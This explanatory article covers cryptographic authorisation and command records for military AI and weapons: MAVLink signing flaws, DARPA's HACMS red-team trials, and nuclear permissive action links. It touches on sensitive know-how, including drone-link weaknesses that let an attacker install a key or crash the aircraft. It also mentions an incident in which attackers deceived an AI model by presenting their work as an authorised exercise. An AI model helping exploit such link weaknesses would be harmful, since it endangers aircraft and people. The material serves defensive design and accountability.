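# Cryptographic authorisation and verifiable records of command for military AI: proposals, obstacles and trials

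## Orders, authority and the cryptography that can record them

Cryptographic authorisation, in a military setting, means attaching a code to an order so that a machine or a person can check the code before acting on the order. Command provenance is the checkable record of where an order came from, who approved or changed it, and what people and machines did under it. Both use tools that banks and software companies use every day, and several authors now propose them for weapons and targeting software that use artificial intelligence. Establishing who gave an order, and whether they were entitled to give it, is an old problem. It gets harder when software finds targets faster than a staff can review them, and when a weapon keeps acting after the last person has stopped controlling it.

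In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, helicopters hit a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha. Two farm workers were killed, and a third, a man named Barakat, lost his right arm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for automated analysis of surveillance images, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Few people knew at the time that Maven was in use there. The military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. An investigator would want to know what the commander saw, how much the software's detection influenced the decision, and under whose authority the helicopters fired.

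### How authority reaches an operator

The American chain of command is a convenient example because much of it is public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, by law, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the heads of the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that conduct operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass orders along but has no command authority. A good record therefore has to show whether someone gave an order or only relayed it.

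Lower in the chain of command, the rules come from doctrine rather than statute. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a joint force commander approves the missions planned in an air tasking order. Each order normally covers 24 hours, so permission to hit a given building can expire from one day to the next. The air commander then passes "engagement authority" to the crews who will fly the missions. The crews must follow the order's special instructions and the rules of engagement, which are directives on when and how forces may fight. Usually five of these orders exist at once, at stages from early planning to assessment afterwards.

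A different process applies to targets that turn up too late for the plan. Authority should then go to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon's operator, and the air commander may delegate it to, for example, the chief of the operations floor. A crew may also need clearance from a radar aircraft or a controller on the ground. Some sensitive targets require a decision from above the joint force commander. Commanders also change who holds this authority during a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* describes how the coalition fighting Islamic State transferred the decision on how much risk to civilians a strike could carry from the head of US Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy.

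At the bottom of the chain, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) requires that engagement orders be "transmitted to, received by, and understood by those engaging the target." Cryptography can help considerably with transmission and receipt, but not with understanding.

### Where AI comes in

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how such software might work in a strike. In their example, the software merges intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a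 confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for an option that uses only aircraft already nearby, and the new option has a bigger blast. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the result. A human authorises the strike, but by then the software has largely shaped the options.

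A remotely operated weapon is uncrewed, and a human chooses its targets over a communications link. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine work this way. CSIS counts three to six people for one drone hitting one target, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. AI has a narrower role here, mostly recognising targets and helping with navigation.

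An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Russia's V2U drone is the current example, though a disputed one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates its deployment to February 2025 and reports that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. A CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably already met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s.

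These categories describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator makes the final call. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto its target, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. A record therefore needs to include the weapon's mode at the moment of attack, not only its model.

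### Four questions about any strike

Whatever the weapon, someone checking a use of force afterwards has four things to establish:

1. Did the order come from the stated source?
2. Did that source have the authority to give it?
3. Did a human judge this particular use of force?
4. Did the machine do what the order said?

A digital signature can show who issued an order without showing that the person had the authority to issue it. Suppose a drone unit receives an order to strike a warehouse with a loitering munition. The order carries a major's genuine digital signature, but the major is authorised to approve strikes only on vehicles.

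Now let a colonel sign instead, one who may approve strikes on buildings. She approves the warehouse as the thirty-first of forty recommendations on her screen, a few seconds after it appears, and never opens the video. The authority is real, but nobody has judged this strike. So give her ten minutes with the footage and the list of protected sites, and let her approve for reasons she could defend to an inquiry. The munition takes off, its image-matching software settles on a similar roof two hundred metres away, and it destroys a grain store. A human did judge the strike, and the machine carried out a different one. (Four yeses would still not make the strike lawful, since a commander with full authority can give a criminal order.)

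Cryptography answers some of these questions better than others. It is good at establishing an order's source. It can also establish authority if someone has written the limits on area, target type and time in a form that a machine can compare with the order. It can perhaps only partly establish execution, because a weapon can sign its own sensor data, but the signature would still be valid if the data misidentified one roof as another.

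Cryptographic records are least useful as evidence of human judgment. A colonel's signature looks the same whether it follows ten minutes of study or a few seconds without any. US Department of Defense policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but pressing an approve button is poor evidence of that judgment. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

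Civilian researchers make much the same division. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates proof of which agent is acting, proof of what it has permission to request, and proof of what it actually ran, and treats the gaps between them as a central open problem. These proofs correspond to source, authority and execution, but none corresponds to human judgment, which matters most in military law and policy.

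### The tools

A hash is a short fixed-length code that a public formula computes from data. SHA-256, a common formula, turns anything from a one-line order to an hour of drone video into 256 bits. Changing a single letter of the order flips about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an investigator who has the hash of a video from the night of a strike can tell whether footage handed over a year later is the same. A hash also hides the data, but only if the data are hard to guess. An eavesdropper who knows that an order reads either "strike" or "hold" can hash both words and compare, so designers mix in a random number before hashing. Because anyone can compute a hash, it gives no protection against an attacker who alters an order and attaches a new hash.

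A message authentication code deals with that attacker by adding a secret key, *k*, which headquarters and the drone unit share. Headquarters computes a code from *k* and the order *m*, written MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the order. The unit repeats the computation with its copy of *k* and accepts the order only if the two codes match. An outsider without *k* cannot produce a matching code. These codes are short and quick to compute, which suits a radio link.

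These codes cannot settle a dispute between the two parties who hold the key, however, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one. Suppose the warehouse turns out to have been full of civilians. The drone unit produces an order reading "strike the warehouse", with a valid code. Headquarters insists that it sent "observe the warehouse", and produces that order, also with a valid code. An investigator who obtains *k* can confirm that both codes are correct but cannot tell from them which order headquarters sent, because either side could have computed either code at any time, including after the strike.

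A digital signature breaks that symmetry by using two keys. Headquarters signs with a private key that it shares with nobody, and everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key. As far as anyone knows, ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one in the schemes in wide use. The drone unit can therefore check an order but cannot forge one. If it produces a signed order to "strike the warehouse", somebody used headquarters' private key to sign those words, and headquarters cannot blame the unit for inventing them.

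Headquarters can still claim that a thief had the key, because a signature shows only which key signed the order. Linking the key to a person takes other evidence, such as who held the card and who was on shift. A signed order also does not prove that the unit received it, so a careful design requires the unit to sign a receipt. An enemy can record a valid message and send it again later, so the protected text has to include a time or a serial number.

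A public key is only a long number, so somebody has to vouch for whose it is. A public-key certificate is a signed statement that ties the key to a name or a post, usually until a set date. The office that signs it may hold a certificate from a higher office, and so on up to a root key that technicians load into the checking machine in advance. Officers can sign grants of authority in the same way. For example, the colonel's general signs a statement that the holder of the colonel's key may approve strikes on buildings west of the canal until 06:00. A series of such grants forms an authorisation chain. To check it, the machine verifies each signature with the key one level up, confirms that no grant is wider than the one above it, and compares the order with the narrowest limits it has found. The major's order would fail this last check.

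Revocation cancels a key or a grant before it expires, for example because someone has lost a card or a general has relieved a colonel of her post. Typically the issuing office publishes a signed list of what it has cancelled, or answers queries about individual keys or grants. Both methods require a connection, so a drone out of radio contact will go on accepting a key that headquarters cancelled an hour ago.

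All of this depends on keeping private keys secret, so designers put them in secure hardware, such as a smart card or a chip on a drone's flight computer. The chip generates the key internally, signs on request and is designed never to release it. This makes the key hard to copy, but someone who has both the card and its PIN can still use it to sign. The chip also cannot check what the screen shows, so compromised software can display one target to the colonel and send the chip a different one to sign with her key.

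### Blocking and recording

Designers can use the same signatures and certificates to build both blocking schemes and recording schemes. A blocking scheme checks an order before the action and prevents the action if the check fails. Release codes for nuclear weapons are the best-known example. A recording scheme, such as a log of a targeting officer's clicks, stores the order, the approval and the outcome but does not prevent the action.

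Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a permission check outside the AI system should block unauthorised actions, preferably using hardware that the AI does not control. His reason is an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. A safeguard inside the model would have been vulnerable to the same deception. Before a high-stakes action, his system would pause for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived. Oktenli also wants proof afterwards of what the machine did, but he offers a set of requirements rather than a tested device.

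*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) combines the two more explicitly. In its proposed architecture, rules of engagement become clauses that a "legal interlock" applies before a system acts, and a register cryptographically records a commander's approval of a mission plan. This too exists only on paper. The paper's worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and lethal autonomous weapons are left to a later paper.

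A blocking scheme can refuse a legitimate order because a certificate has expired or the enemy has jammed the approval, and soldiers may die waiting for it. A recording scheme doesn't prevent a bad strike, and it helps only if someone with power over the people involved later reads the log. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing accountability with the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output.

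The choice is also limited because a gate can test only what is knowable before the weapon fires. It can check the source of an order and the limits of the signer's authority. It can force the colonel to wait thirty seconds or open the video, but it can't make her think about what she sees. Only a record can show whether the munition hit the right roof.

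## Authenticated commands on drone and weapon links

The simplest blocking scheme, link authentication, works on the radio link between a drone and its operator. Before the autopilot acts on a command, it checks a code attached to the message and discards the message if the code is wrong. This addresses only the first of the four questions about a strike, whether the order came from the stated source. But engineers have built link authentication, flown it and paid people to attack it, while several of the more ambitious schemes have only been proposed.

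### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

MAVLink is an open protocol for the short messages that pass between a drone and its ground station. Two widely used open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, rely on it for messages ranging from battery readings to the command that starts the motors. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies an optional signing feature in version 2. Despite the feature's name, it produces a message authentication code rather than a digital signature, because both ends of the link share a 32-byte secret key.

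Signing adds 13 bytes to the end of each message:

| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 1 byte | Identifies the channel, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Counts units of 10 microseconds since 1 January 2015 |
| Code | 6 bytes | Shows that the sender held the key |

To compute the code, the sender joins the key, the message, the link ID and the timestamp end to end, runs the result through SHA-256, and keeps only the first 48 of the 256 bits:

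code = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

The receiver then checks the code with its own copy of the key.

The timestamp guards against replay, the re-sending of a recorded command. MAVLink requires every message in a stream to carry a later timestamp than the one before, and the receiver discards anything older. The receiver accepts the first message in a stream if its timestamp is no more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

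This works only if the drone keeps track of time while it is switched off. MAVLink advises saving the timestamp to permanent storage, ideally every minute. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves it when someone installs a key and on an orderly shutdown, but most operators just pull the battery. A drone with no other source of time could then restart with its clock weeks behind, and it might accept a command recorded on last week's flight as new until GPS or a new signed message corrected the clock.

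Cutting the code to 48 bits saves 26 bytes on every message, which matters on a slow radio. It also makes forgery easier, but the chance of success is still very small. There are 2^48 possible codes, about 281 trillion. If a forger without the key sent a thousand guesses a second throughout an hour-long flight, the chance that any of the 3.6 million guesses would be accepted is about 1 in 78 million. That chance still matters because a single forged message can end a flight. The forger can't test guesses in advance, because only someone with the key can tell a right code from a wrong one. A plain hash would have to be much longer than 48 bits, because anyone can compute it.

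The key is a better target than the code. Nobody can guess 32 random bytes, but MAVLink also allows a ground station to make the key by hashing a phrase that the user types in. An attacker who has recorded a few signed messages can then test millions of likely phrases offline until one produces matching codes, however long the codes are.

### Off until someone installs a key

Neither PX4 nor ArduPilot turns on message signing by default on a new drone. If PX4 finds no key on its memory card at startup, it sends all messages unsigned and accepts every message it receives. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* describes how the user creates a key in the ground-station program and loads it into the autopilot. Even then, signing does not cover USB connections or ports that still use the first version of the MAVLink protocol.

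According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an attacker within range of an unsecured drone can change any flight setting, overwrite the mission, stop the motors or crash the aircraft. PX4 says the link is intentionally open by default, for development and testing, and leaves it to the company that builds the finished drone to secure it.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA treated that default as a vulnerability in March 2026, after Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation reported it. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) records a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists the defence industry among the affected sectors and states that CISA had received no reports of the weakness being exploited. The remedy is for the builder to switch signing on, since there is no faulty code to repair.

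PX4 users had been waiting for that switch. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a question on the project's forum, John noted that the developers had merged none of the earlier proposals, one of which had been open since 2021. Under an earlier version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot accepted a key only over a USB cable. It now accepts one over any link, and a drone without a key cannot verify the first one it receives. A stranger who reaches the drone before its owner can therefore install a key and lock the owner out. The owner must then delete the key file from the memory card by hand. PX4 tells builders to install the key before exposing the drone to an untrusted link.

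Even with signing on, PX4 accepts unsigned "heartbeat" messages, which announce that a device is present, and unsigned radio status reports, because some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign. An attacker can fake both. Signing also does not encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read commands and positions. The protocol was audited when its designers drafted it, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation.

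The shared key also makes it harder to trace a command to the device that sent it. The ground station, the autopilot, and any camera or onboard computer that exchanges messages with them all hold the key, so each can produce a valid command in the name of any other. According to PX4, signing shows that a message comes from a device with the key, "not which device sent it."

### Certified encryption for drones that may not come back

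Armed forces with larger budgets protect the link differently. US military rules have required "Type 1" encryption on the control links of armed drones, while allowing encryption that meets an ordinary federal standard on unarmed ones. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies Type 1 equipment for protecting classified information. Encryption alone only hides a message, but modern schemes usually add authentication so that the receiver also rejects forgeries. PX4 recommends this combination, in the radio or in the network software, as an alternative to MAVLink's signing.

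The difficulty with Type 1 equipment is keeping custody of it. According to Curtiss-Wright, a company that sells encryption products, a device may itself be classified, in which case its owners must follow special rules for transporting, securing and storing it. Developing a new device normally requires the sponsorship of a major military programme. The custody rules are practical for a large aircraft that returns every night to a guarded hangar, but they make little sense for a quadcopter in a scout's backpack or a munition that destroys itself on every successful flight, because someone has to account for a device that is expected to be lost.

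In 2014 the US Air Force asked industry for a smaller encryption module. Its request stated that no existing module that could be built into small tactical devices met all of its security needs, according to Defense One's *Air Force wants 'mini crypto' devices for battlefield ops* (2014). The resulting module, Mini Crypto, is about the size of a cracker. Hanscom Air Force Base's *A chip that scrambles* says it draws 400 milliwatts, roughly as much as a hearing aid. It generates its own key for each session, so no soldier has to load one by hand. The Air Force described the chip as "losable" in *Mini Crypto chip is a self-contained encryption engine* (2017). It falls into a less restrictive handling class, which removes the duty to track and retrieve it, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2017).

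Shephard Media reported that the Air Force then placed an initial order for 1,000 of them with the manufacturer, Viasat. Other suppliers have taken the same approach. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Data and Comms Protection for Unmanned Systems* advertises a Type 1 encryptor with reduced handling and accountability requirements for high-risk missions. So the custody problem is partly solved, at least for buyers who can get NSA-certified hardware. Protecting the keys when an enemy recovers the drone is a separate problem.

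### Predator video and the lost RQ-170

The two best-known security failures on American drones both bypassed the command link. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Iranian-backed militants in Iraq had been capturing unencrypted live video from US drones with SkyGrabber, a $25.95 Russian program written to intercept other people's music and film downloads. American troops found the recordings on captured laptops, the first in December 2008 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*.

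*US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that the US government had known of the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that its adversaries could not exploit it. Encrypting the ten-year-old system was also awkward because it meant upgrading several components between the aircraft and the ground. There was no evidence that the militants could steer the drones or interfere with their flight.

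They only watched the video, but *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) describes discussions among the Joint Chiefs in 2004 and 2005 about an enemy intercepting it, doctoring it and feeding it to commanders in the field. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern. It deserved more attention, because an enemy who doctors the video doesn't need to tamper with an authenticated command link. The false picture can lead the operator to send a genuine order to hit the wrong building.

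The second case is less clear. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the control link, which forced the aircraft on to autopilot. He said they then transmitted false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to the difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites.

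A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". American officials blamed a malfunction, though they could not explain how the drone had reached the ground in one piece. Goldsmith (2011) also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, and The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not include landing by itself. However, Western specialists told the Monitor that the method was plausible. The public evidence is inconclusive. If the engineer was telling the truth, better authentication of commands would not have saved the aircraft, because his team never sent it any. He said they landed it "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications".

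### The helicopter that DARPA let hackers attack

A sound link can also fail if an attacker gets into the drone's own software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether engineers could build vehicles that would withstand such attacks. The programme used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack both.

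In 2013 the red team easily hijacked the original version of the quadcopter, whose link was unencrypted. The team broke into the original helicopter in less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

The helicopter has one computer that flies it and another, the mission computer, that communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission software was originally one large program on the Linux operating system, so a break-in at any point exposed all of it. The engineers moved it to seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can reach. Because seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, researchers have been able to verify it formally, which means proving with computer-checked mathematics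 that it does what its specification requires. They also proved isolation, meaning that a program in one compartment cannot alter data in another unless the design allows it.

The engineers put the cryptography in its own compartment on top of this kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the arrangement on the quadcopter. Messages from the radio go to the cryptographic component, which alone holds the keys, and it passes only authenticated commands to the flight computer. The camera software stayed on Linux in a separate compartment, and the designers assumed that someone would break into it. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding on the helicopter.

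The red team had more help than any real enemy could expect. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, recalls that its members had the source code and documentation and sat in on design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that they had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When they failed, DARPA gave them full control of the camera compartment, but they could not break out of it into the rest of the system. In February 2017 they tried again in flight, near Mesa, Arizona, using rogue camera software that attempted to change the helicopter's route and a virus on a maintenance USB stick. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

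This is the strongest evidence so far that an aircraft can be made to ignore commands from people who lack the key. The proofs covered the kernel and parts of its configuration, but no single theorem covered the whole aircraft. The evidence is therefore narrower than might be suggested by DARPA's summary, which says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system. The designers also left jamming out of scope and assumed that the cryptography was strong. In the flight demonstrations, the quadcopter withstood attacks over a radio link, while the attacks on the helicopter came through its USB port and camera software.

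A later demonstration at DEF CON, a hacker conference, showed more clearly how link encryption depends on onboard software. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how attackers got in through the camera of a conventional quadcopter, overwrote the keys that protected its control link and flew it back to their own base. The version with verified software withstood the attack. A PX4 drone whose camera holds the shared signing key is exposed to a similar attack, in which the attacker would not need to replace the key.

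In continuing work on the approach, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running its software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, inside a compartment on the seL4 kernel, which controlled everything that went in or out. The test was a simulated surveillance mission with real hardware in the loop, and no drones flew. Such a compartment would be a natural place for the kind of permission check outside the AI that Oktenli calls for.

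### From a genuine command to an authorised one

The HACMS engineers assumed that "all commands sent by an authorized user are legitimate", including a command to crash the aircraft. They thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user might need to do with a military drone. They also conceded that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. Their assumption is reasonable for protecting a helicopter from hackers, but not for an investigator, who must establish, among other things, whether the user had the authority to give that particular order.

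Some military links check slightly more than the sender's key. Under STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling drones, each ground station has a level of control. One station may only point the camera, while another may also set new waypoints. Cofer and colleagues used software to verify that the Little Bird would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low. This check applies to stations and functions, so it would not reject a strike on a warehouse ordered by a major who may approve strikes only on vehicles. To reject that order, the machine would need signed grants of limited authority as well as an authenticated link.

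The MAVLink code covers the contents of a message, the numbers of the sending system and component, the link and the time. None of these identifies the person who sent the command or their rank. If three soldiers take turns at one ground station during a night, all three send commands under the same key. The codes may also be missing from saved logs, because MAVLink advises developers to strip them first so that attackers cannot collect them. This is sound security practice, but it means that an investigator cannot use the codes to check the logged commands.

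A valid authentication code does not show that a human was involved in a command. An onboard computer running target-recognition software can hold the same key as the pilot's ground station, and the autopilot will accept a command to dive from either.

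## Nuclear release codes: weapons that will not work without authorisation

The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and this is the longest-running attempt to make a weapon depend on proof of authorisation. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), are built into or attached to a weapon and prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Most of the engineering is still secret, but declassified papers, a laboratory's internal history and the accounts of former officers describe how the system developed and where it had problems.

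### Where the locks came from

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with a congressional committee. At a West German airfield he saw fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs, and the German pilots had virtual control over them. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure. Agnew told him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts the story.

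In June 1962, President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every American nuclear weapon deployed with NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, in increasing order of technical difficulty: stop a lone "psychotic", satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control, prevent American and allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle, and keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably stop the lone individual and would deter troops. Keeping a seized weapon useless would require it to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had built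 such a weapon.

Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify would temporarily get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and be finished by August 1964. The protection depended as much on who held the numbers as on the locks. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could hold them at any level and, in an emergency, could give them to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would make the weapons as ready to use as before, but would also remove the added control.

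The armed forces resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), they came to accept the locks because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. But installation was slow. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and in 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

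### What is public about the mechanism

Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a security clearance, pieced together what he could from technical reports and freedom-of-information requests. Recent PAL codes have 6 or 12 digits, which is very short by cryptographic standards. A 6-digit code has only a million possible values. The designers compensated by making the weapon permanently disable itself after too many wrong codes. The permitted number is secret, but if it were ten, a thief guessing a 6-digit code at random would have one chance in 100,000. MAVLink's code has to be much longer because a forger can keep guessing for the whole flight.

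Limiting guesses lets anyone who can enter codes ruin the weapon by entering wrong ones. This risk is tolerable for a bomb in a guarded vault, but much less so for a drone that takes commands over an open radio channel.

A short code is no use if a thief can open the casing and wire around the lock. The early locks were difficult but possible to bypass, but Bellovin found no sign that anyone can bypass the newest type, Category F. His best reconstruction is that the lock sits behind a tamper-resistant skin and interrupts something every detonation needs, probably the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The secret that restores the supply is not stored in the lock, so taking the lock apart would not reveal it.

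Documents can also reveal how a weapon works. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls spotting an "Achilles heel" as a young manager at Sandia, the laboratory that became responsible for the locks. Sandia was supplying the armed forces with manuals and training courses that described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail.

Nuclear weapons also have a separate device that guards against accidents. It waits for a 24-bit signal that a fire or a crash is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks up if a single bit is wrong. Engineers say its purpose is to require a clear sign of "human intent", but the pattern is not classified, and a correct signal is no evidence that the sender had authority or had thought about the decision.

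The locks may also have contributed to the invention of digital signatures. Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA, said that Memorandum 160 was the basis for the agency's own invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin could not confirm this. He suspects that the need to authenticate arming codes led the agency to signatures, but PAL codes are too short for any known public-key scheme. Engineers did build a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but it never entered service.

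### From the president to the launch crew

The president does not carry the codes that open these locks. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reconstructs the American procedure from documents and from interviews with former officials. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The president confers with advisers over a secure line and chooses a strike, normally from a book of prepared options that a military aide carries in a briefcase.
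2. To prove identity, the president gives a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the NSA reportedly generates the code at random each day.
3. The command centre at the Pentagon converts the decision into an emergency action message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending it could take a minute.
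4. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed authenticator card, and compare its codes with those in the message.
5. If the codes match, a missile crew enters the plan number and the unlock codes, and its two officers turn their launch keys together at the set time.

Bill Clinton reportedly lost the biscuit for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his from a hospital bin.

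The two-person rule applies to everyone below the president. Both officers in a Minuteman launch centre must agree that the order is valid. Each can open only one of the two locks on the safe, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch, so four officers can fire the missiles even if the other six refuse. These rules prevent one officer from launching alone, and also prevent a few objectors from blocking the president's order. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people and about 15 minutes from receipt of the order. Land-based missiles could leave their silos in as little as two minutes.

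Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, described a serious weakness in the Cold War version. In an email that Burr quotes, he wrote that two crew members could have composed a "complete valid and authentic launch order" for the entire strategic missile force. If so, whoever could check an order could also forge one, as with a message authentication code.

Nuclear orders are also unusually easy to authenticate because only the president can order nuclear use. Proof that an order came from the president therefore also shows that the sender had the authority to give it. A major's or colonel's authority depends on the target, the place and the time, so proof of who sent the order is not enough.

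None of these codes tests whether an order is lawful or wise. The president may ask military advisers for their views, but according to the Congressional Research Service they "are then required to transmit and implement the orders". Officers must still refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. Very few people can ask such questions. A crew in an underground launch centre receives a valid message without reasons and has to presume that somebody senior has already considered the law.

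Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if the president ordered a launch. They had no obligation to obey him, and a missile crew could not have told from the launch message whether anyone had consulted either man.

### Always and never

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a strict "always/never" requirement. Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out the president's order, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without that order or by accident. The two demands conflict because each additional check can also fail and block a genuine order.

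Early Cold War presidents favoured "always" by giving out authority in advance. Dwight Eisenhower's first standing permission, in April 1956, let air defence units use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they lacked the time or means to reach him. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. Lyndon Johnson cut the orders back after every adviser at an October 1968 meeting urged him to revise them. A perfect lock would not have protected against such orders, because a commander who followed them would have had genuine authority.

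The United States offered the Soviet Union lock technology in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined, choosing instead to rely on "people watching people who watched still other people". Control was split between the military, the KGB and a political officer.

### The eight zeros

Blair famously claimed that for years the launch code for Minuteman missiles was 00000000. The military denied this to Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

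Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition instructed crews to keep the eight code switches on the "launch enable panel" at 00000000 under normal conditions. The wartime checklist had no step for changing them. A crew member turned a switch beside them, and the panel sent its code to unlock the missiles. By March 1978 the manual described a new panel and included a new step, in which the crew entered an unlock code received from outside.

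A declassified history from Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, explains the change. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it would let one officer sleep on duty to make the longer rota bearable. That weakened the two-person rule, so the command had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it. Blair adds that crews had already been napping for years, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored this.

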